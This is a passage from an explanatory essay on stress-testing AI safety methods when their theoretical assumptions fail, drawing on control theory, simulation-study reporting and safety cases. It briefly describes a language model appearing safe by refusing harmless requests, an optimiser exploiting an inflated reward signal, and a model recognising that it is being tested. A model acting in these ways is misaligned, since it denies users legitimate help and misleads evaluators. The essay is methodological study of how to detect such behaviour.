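Stigler (1977), in *Do Robust Estimators Work with Real Data?*, checked whether such results carried over to real measurements. He applied eleven estimators to 20 historical data sets, including measurements of the speed of light from around 1880, and compared the estimates with modern values. Dropping a few extreme values gave some improvement over the plain mean, but the mean did about as well as many of the newer methods. One possible reason is that a miscalibrated instrument shifts every estimate by the same amount. The mean's performance shows that a method can do badly under violations designed to expose its weaknesses and still do fine under those that occur in real data.

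### A controller that fails after a long quiet period

The length of each run also affects the curve. Adaptive controllers, which adjust their own settings while operating a machine, are a well-known example. In the late 1970s, theorists proved that several designs were stable, assuming that the designer knew the machine's *relative degree*, which is roughly how directly its output responds to its input. Real machines have small, fast effects that designers leave out of their models, and these make the assumption false.

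In *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (1985), Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues simulated an adaptive controller designed for a machine that responds in about one second, but the simulated machine had an extra component that settled about 15 times faster. They set the target output to a constant 2 and added a small wave, with a height of 0.5, to the measured output. The output seemed to settle into a steady ripple, but one of the controller's settings was drifting, and after several minutes the system became unstable.

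The controller adjusts this setting at a rate proportional to the output error times a filtered copy of the output. Both contain the wave, so their product contains something close to the wave's square. Unlike the wave itself, the square doesn't average zero, so the setting keeps moving in one direction. Halving the wave halves both factors, which makes the drift four times slower. As Rohrs and colleagues report, the time to failure is inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance that remains in the output.

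This makes it possible to calculate how misleading a short test would be. Suppose that a disturbance of 0.5 causes failure after 500 seconds.

| Length of each run | Smallest disturbance that causes a failure |
|---|---|
| 500 seconds | 0.5 |
| 1 hour | 0.19 |
| 1 day | 0.04 |
| 1 year | 0.002 |

According to Rohrs and colleagues, even the smallest disturbance makes the system unstable if it lasts long enough. A tester with one-hour runs would find a sudden failure at 0.19, a threshold set by the length of the test, and might wrongly conclude that smaller disturbances are harmless.

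To choose the length of a run, a tester should record the system's internal settings as well as its output. If a setting has to move by 10 units before the system fails, and it moves by less than 0.1 in an hour, failure is more than 100 hours away at that rate, so an hour-long test is too short for a system that will run for a year. Instead of running a longer test, the tester can speed up the drift with larger disturbances, check that halving the disturbance quadruples the time to failure, and extrapolate. Extrapolation needs care because the distance a setting has to move before failure can also change. In another of the simulations, the neglected component was less well damped and the disturbance was only 0.1. The settings drifted more slowly but didn't have to move as far, and the system failed after about the same time.

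Safety methods can also drift quietly in this way. In Overman and Bayati's printed update, for example, the penalty weight keeps falling during a long safe period, and a 100-step test would barely show the decline.

In an earlier version of the paper, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983) concluded that these algorithms could not be used for practical control. The milder 1985 version says they can't be used with confidence as published. In a commentary printed with it, the control theorist Karl Åström points out that several practical systems already checked whether their input signals were informative enough, and added a test signal or stopped adapting when they weren't. He sums this up as "don't fit a model to bad data". In *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues describe a later remedy, which keeps the settings inside a fixed boundary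 so they can't drift indefinitely.

### What makes a decline gradual

A tester who knows the mechanism can often predict the shape of the curve and decide where to put the test points.

A bound that grows continuously with the size of the violation is one reason to expect a gradual decline. If the failure rate is provably at most 5% plus the size of the shift, a shift of 1% can't raise it above 6%. The rate could still jump from 0 to 6%, because the bound limits only how high it goes, so a loose bound allows large jumps.

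Corrective feedback also helps keep decline gradual. Suppose a system corrects 10% of its error at each step while a disturbance adds 0.1. The error settles at 1, where correction removes as much as the disturbance adds, and doubling the disturbance doubles the error to 2. If the system corrects only 1% of its error, the original disturbance produces an error of 10. If it corrects none, the error grows forever, much like the drifting setting in the adaptive controller. Harm therefore grows gradually with the disturbance but can rise sharply as correction weakens, so a tester should vary both.

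*On a stability criterion for continuous slow adaptation* (Kokotovic, Riedle and Praly, 1985) describes many studies that looked for stability in which errors shrink exponentially, because such stability lets a system tolerate modelling errors. Rohrs and colleagues caution that the tolerable error may be extremely small.

### What makes a failure sudden

The more voters a majority vote has, the more steeply its error rate rises as each voter's error rate passes 50%. With 21 independent voters, the chance of a wrong majority rises from 43% to 57% as each voter's error rate goes from 48% to 52%. With 2,001 voters, it rises from about 4% to 96%. The rise is still continuous, but no ordinary experiment could distinguish it from a jump. Adding voters makes the system safer while each voter's error rate is below 50%, but it also removes most of the warning before the system fails.

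Spare capacity can hide damage in the same way. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) reviews studies of compressed language models, in which performance collapses once compression passes a certain point. Larger models can take more compression because they have more redundancy. A flat curve may therefore mean that the violation does nothing, or that it is using up spare capacity. Measuring that capacity directly, for example by counting how many voters are still correct, would show which.

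Small risks add up when the harm is irreversible. If a robot has a 0.001% chance of breaking at each step, it has about a 10% chance of breaking within 10,000 steps. At 0.01% per step, the chance is 63%, and at 0.1% the robot is almost certain to break. A pass/fail score isn't an artefact here, because it records whether the robot actually broke. The continuous score is still worth recording as an early warning, but it shouldn't replace the count of broken robots.

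An optimiser's true reward can drop in a single jump even when an error grows gradually. Suppose an agent picks whichever of two options has the higher observed reward. One is worth 0.9. The other is worth 0.1, but an error inflates its observed reward. While the error is below 0.8, the agent picks the good option and the error does no harm. Just above 0.8, the agent switches, and its true reward falls from 0.9 to 0.1. An agent that chose at random, with a mild preference for the higher observed reward, would do worse when the error was small, but its true reward would decline smoothly as the error grew.

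An optimiser that searches more options is more likely to find one with a large error. The violation size that causes failure can therefore shrink as training continues, even though the errors stay the same. A tester can check for this by drawing the curve at several stages of training. If the failure point keeps moving towards smaller violations, the last curve measured overstates how large a violation the method will withstand after further training.

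## Reporting the results

A curve of harm against violation size is hard to judge without knowing how the testers produced it. They may have stopped the series just before the method failed, left out the runs that crashed, or chosen the one kind of violation that the method handles well. Statisticians have the same problems with their simulation experiments, and much of their advice also applies to testing safety methods.

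### The five parts of ADEMP

*Using simulation studies to evaluate statistical methods* (Morris, White and Crowther, 2017) introduced ADEMP, a scheme for planning and reporting such experiments. The letters stand for aims, data-generating mechanisms, estimands, methods and performance measures. An *estimand* is the quantity a method is meant to estimate, such as the true effect of a drug. For a safety method, the closest equivalent is usually the true harm.

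| Part | In a test outside a method's assumptions |
|---|---|
| Aims | A specific question, such as the share of wrong rewards at which regret exceeds the bound |
| Data-generating mechanisms | The broken assumption, and the sizes and placement of the violations |
| Estimands | The true harm, as distinct from the signal the method receives |
| Methods | The exact version tested, a naive method, and the same method given the true information |
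| Performance measures | Average harm, worst harm, share of unsafe runs and share of runs with no result, each with its uncertainty |

Morris and colleagues distinguish studies showing that a method can work from studies meant to "stretch or break methods". Both are useful, but readers need to know which kind they are reading. If testers chose the conditions to cause failure, the failure rate doesn't indicate how often the method fails in ordinary use.

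ADEMP has no entry for theorems, so a test of a proved method needs some further items:

- the theorem and all its assumptions, including those its authors didn't number;
- whether the testers kept, broke or couldn't check each assumption;
- the unit of violation and how they measured it;
- results with every assumption met;
- the whole curve, with individual runs visible and the worst ones identified;
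- known differences between the algorithm in the proof and the program.

Papers normally list their assumptions already. *ThinkSafe* (2026), a paper on training language models to be safe, includes an author checklist with a question on whether each theoretical result has a full set of assumptions and a complete proof. Papers less often record what happened to each assumption in the experiment, which matters because testers can break one by accident. For instance, Everitt and colleagues' grids had too few high-reward tiles for their theorem to apply.

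Researchers often leave out the uncertainty. *Simulation Studies for Methodological Research in Psychology* (Siepe, Bartoš and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 100 articles with simulation studies. Of these, 77% gave no measure of uncertainty, only 8% justified the number of repetitions, and 64% did not provide usable access to their code. If 10 of 100 runs fail, the standard error of the failure rate is √(0.1 × 0.9 / 100), or 3 percentage points, so a rise from 10% to 13% at the next violation size could easily be due to chance.

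*Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes draft guidance for AI evaluations that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released for public comment in January 2026. The draft has a section on analysing and reporting results. In separate work on 22 language models and three benchmarks, NIST showed that explicit statistical models often quantify uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

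### Runs that end without a result

Like Seldonian algorithms, other methods can look safe by doing nothing. For example, a robot can avoid breaking a vase by never moving, or a language model can avoid giving harmful answers by refusing every request. Reports should therefore count crashes, stalled runs, refusals and "no solution" outcomes at every size of assumption violation.

Suppose two methods each run 100 times with the same broken assumption. Method A returns 40 models, of which 4 are unsafe. Method B returns 100 models, of which 6 are unsafe.

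| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that returned an unsafe model | 4% | 6% |
| Returned models that were unsafe | 10% | 6% |
| Runs with no solution | 60% | 0% |

A Seldonian guarantee limits the share of runs that return an unsafe model. A does better on that measure, but a model it returns is more likely to be unsafe. Under HC-RLHF's theorem, A's 60 runs with no solution count as safe by definition, but developers may respond to such a run by going back to an older model. If the older model is unsafe, 64 of A's 100 runs end with an unsafe model in use.

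*Handling Missingness, Failures, and Non-Convergence in Simulation Studies* (Pawel, Bartoš and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 482 simulation studies and found that only 23% mentioned runs without a valid result. Studies that explained how they handled such runs most often excluded them only for the method that failed and kept the other methods' results. This makes a method that fails on the hardest data look better than it is, because its average then comes from easier data than the other methods' averages. The paper recommends reporting the number of such runs even when it is zero, since readers otherwise can't tell whether every run worked or nobody checked.

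One of their examples is a rule of thumb in medical statistics that calls for at least ten events (such as deaths) for each variable in a certain type of model. The simulation study behind the rule has over 8,000 citations. Later researchers found that the study's results depended on how it handled runs in which the model couldn't be fitted. Such runs are more common when there are few events per variable.

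Reports should count a language model's refusals of harmful and harmless requests separately. Developers may want the model to refuse harmful requests, but it may also appear to stay safe as the violation of an assumption grows because it refuses more harmless ones.

### An invented method that appeared to beat its rivals

Pawel, Kook and Reeve (2022), in *Pitfalls and Potentials in Simulation Studies*, showed how selective choices can make a method look better than it is. They invented a prediction method called AINET, which they didn't expect to improve on an established method, the elastic net. They published their plan in advance, ran the comparison, and found that the two performed almost identically. Then they changed the study in three steps:

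1. They altered the simulated data until AINET beat some of its rivals in some conditions.
2. They removed the elastic net, because AINET was still hardly any better than it.
3. They reported only the conditions with few events per variable, which favoured AINET.

AINET now looked better than established methods. Each change also had a respectable excuse, such as keeping the results concise for a journal. Pawel, Kook and Reeve stress that honest researchers can make such choices without realising it.

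A single demonstration doesn't prove that these steps would work for every method, but testers of safety methods have the same freedom. They could break only the assumptions that their method tolerates, leave out a naive method that does just as well, or stop testing at 9% wrong rewards when their method starts to fail at 10%. They could also add noise, which hid the effect of a wrong kernel in one test of SafeOpt.

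### Publishing the plan first

*Preregistration* means publishing a dated plan before running a study. Siepe and colleagues provide an ADEMP-based template for simulation studies, and suggest that researchers with clear expectations state in advance what performance would be acceptable. For example, a tester might write that an unsafe rate above 8% at a violation size of 10% counts as a failure. Without such a statement, the tester may be tempted to describe the decline as graceful even if the rate is 12%.

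The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) treats preregistration as best practice for AI evaluations too. The Network, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, describes preregistration as approving the experiments and draft reports before the evaluators start working with the model. The document mainly covers automated tests of what models can do and leaves out tests of how they tend to behave. Much of its advice, such as keeping full logs and choosing worst-case statistics when assessing risk, still applies to stress tests.

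Preregistration is easier to get round in simulations than in medical trials, because a researcher can try many designs in an afternoon and then register one that gives favourable results. The Overleaf version of the template includes a partial remedy, tying the random seed to a future event such as a lottery draw, so that the reported runs must take place after the draw. But a study with thousands of repetitions gives nearly the same result with any seed, so the researcher could still have tried the same design beforehand with a different one. Trying designs in secret is harder when each run involves training a large language model.

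Registering too early can also hinder a study. *Why, When, And How To (Or Not To) Preregister A Simulation Study* (Siepe, Bartoš and colleagues, 2026) argues that studies of mature methods benefit more from preregistration than early studies of new ones. For a stress test, it makes sense to explore freely until it is clear which violations matter, then register the final series and run it on fresh data. The Network similarly advises evaluators to adjust their procedure on one set of test questions and report results on another, and it considers failure to do so one of the most common and consequential mistakes.

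### A model report for changing prompts

The report below extends the earlier HC-RLHF example, in which a new kind of prompt appears after release. All the figures are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Aim | Find the share of new prompts at which approved models exceed the cost limit |
| Theorem | At most 5% of runs return a model whose average cost is above zero |
| Assumption broken | Future prompts resemble the test prompts |
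| Assumptions left untested | The cost model measures real harm; zero is an acceptable average cost; nobody corrupted the test data |
| Unit of violation | Share of prompts in a language absent from the test data |
| Runs | 20 training runs on fresh data: 14 returned a model, 6 found no solution, none crashed |
| Control | The safety test rejected a deliberately harmful model |
| Implementation gap | The printed algorithm doesn't subtract the cost threshold, which has no effect here because the threshold is zero |

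The results cover the 14 returned models.

| New prompts | Average cost, typical model | Average cost, first model to fail | Models above the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −0.05 | −0.045 | 0 of 14 |
| 5% | −0.02 | −0.01 | 0 of 14 |
| 10% | 0.005 | 0.03 | 9 of 14 |
| 20% | 0.06 | 0.10 | 14 of 14 |

The first model exceeded the limit at 6% new prompts and the last at 14%. The new prompts had an average cost of about 0.5 on a typical model, whatever their share.

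These results support the conclusion that all 14 models stayed within the limit when 5% of prompts were in the new language, and that most exceeded it at 10%. They don't show that HC-RLHF tolerates any 5% change in prompts, because the typical model would exceed the limit at 4.8% if the new prompts had a cost of 1 instead of 0.5. They also don't show that the model is safe for speakers of the new language, since their prompts had an average cost of 0.5.

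None of the 20 runs without new prompts returned an unsafe model, but this doesn't confirm the original guarantee. At 95% confidence, the result is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 14%, and showing that the rate is below 5% would take at least 59 runs without a failure.

### Questions for a reviewer

A flat curve of performance against violation size is reassuring only if it extends to the violations people expect in use, so a reviewer should ask what that expectation is based on. Very large violations can also be uninformative. For example, every method that relies on preference labels fails when half of them are flipped at random.

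A report should say whether the testers placed the violation in the worst plausible way. Testers who tried three ways of corrupting the data have much weaker evidence about the worst case than testers who searched thousands. Only plausible cases should count, because an attacker who controls every sensor can defeat any method. The report should therefore describe who could cause the violation, what they would need to know and how many records they could change.

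It matters whether a method's designers also chose its tests, because they usually know which conditions suit it and may avoid the others without meaning to. Fiedler and colleagues, for example, gave their own method LoSBO a correct slope limit in the experiment where it did best. Pawel, Kook and Reeve suggest having one group generate the data and another analyse them, or hiding the methods' names until the analysis is ready. They also want reviewers to encourage tests in which a method is expected to do badly or break down. Designers' tests still have value, and a failure that designers report in their own method is especially believable.

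### From a stress test to a safety argument

A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe. The aerospace, nuclear and car industries have long used safety cases, and leading AI developers now include them in their safety policies (Feakins 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*). Stress tests can add evidence to a safety case about what happens if a theorem's assumptions are false, which the theorem leaves open.

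Suppose a theorem limits the chance of unacceptable harm to 5%, and a stress test supports a limit of 10% for violations of the theorem's assumptions up to a certain size. The argument might look like this, with invented probabilities for each case.

| Case | Chance of the case | Limit on the chance of harm | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| All assumptions hold | 90% | 5%, from the theorem | 4.5% |
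| Violation within the tested range | 8% | 10%, from the stress test | 0.8% |
| Larger or untested violation | 2% | 100%, for lack of evidence | 2.0% |

The total is 7.3%. Without the stress test, the 8% case would also need a limit of 100%, and the total would be 14.5%. The chances of the cases are the least well-supported numbers, since they come from monitoring or judgement. If the chance of a larger or untested violation were 10% and the chance that all assumptions hold were 82%, the total would rise from 7.3% to 14.9%.

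A stress test can also weaken a safety case. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) uses the term *defeaters* for doubts about such a case and discusses how to decide which to resolve first. If a method fails suddenly when its assumptions are violated by an amount likely to occur in use, that would be a serious defeater, even if the theorem is correct.

Developers may combine a proof with tests in the hope that one makes up for the other's flaws. The theoretical part of *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) is an "asymptotic guarantee", an argument that high performance in training implies approximate alignment. It could be combined with tests of behaviour or studies of the model's internals. The researchers hope that independent arguments could together make a decent case, although they don't think their sketch can support a strong one yet.

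If two arguments each have a 10% chance of being wrong, and their errors are independent, both are wrong only 1% of the time. But suppose both rely on the same measure of harm, which has a 5% chance of being flawed enough to defeat them both. If each argument's total chance of error is still 10%, and their other errors are independent, the chance that both are wrong is about 5.3%. A proof and a stress test that share a measure of harm are therefore much weaker together than they would be if their errors were fully independent.

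### Whether toy environments tell us about deployed systems

Researchers disagree about how much a small grid or an artificial function can add to such an argument. Morris and colleagues defend unrealistically extreme simulations as a way to learn when and how methods fail. Siepe and colleagues compare simulation to a controlled experiment, and testing on a real data set to a case study. In a simulation, the tester knows the truth and can change one condition at a time.

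People deciding whether to release a model need evidence about real use. The Network advises evaluators to imitate the conditions of use as closely as is practical and to avoid highly artificial scenarios. It also notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to show *external validity*, meaning that their results carry over to the real world. A grid may leave out what causes failures in real use, such as a model recognising that it is being tested.

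Work on side effects gives some evidence for both positions. The weakness of the starting-state penalty in the sushi gridworld also appeared in the much larger SafeLife worlds, but the best number of auxiliary goals differed between the two.

Toy environments are probably more reliable for showing why a method works or fails than for measuring how well it works. A failure in a toy environment refutes the claim that a method always works outside its assumptions, but a success is weak evidence that the method will work in a deployed system.

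Testers can check whether a result carries over by making a prediction before running the realistic experiment. Morris and colleagues describe a similar check for simulations that vary one factor at a time, in which researchers predict the result of an untested combination and then run it. If a grid suggests that harm starts to rise when 10% of rewards are wrong, testers could predict roughly the same threshold for a language model and measure harm at 5%, 10% and 20%. If harm rises at 5% instead, the grid left out something that makes the language model more fragile, and testers should not use its curve to set a deployment limit.
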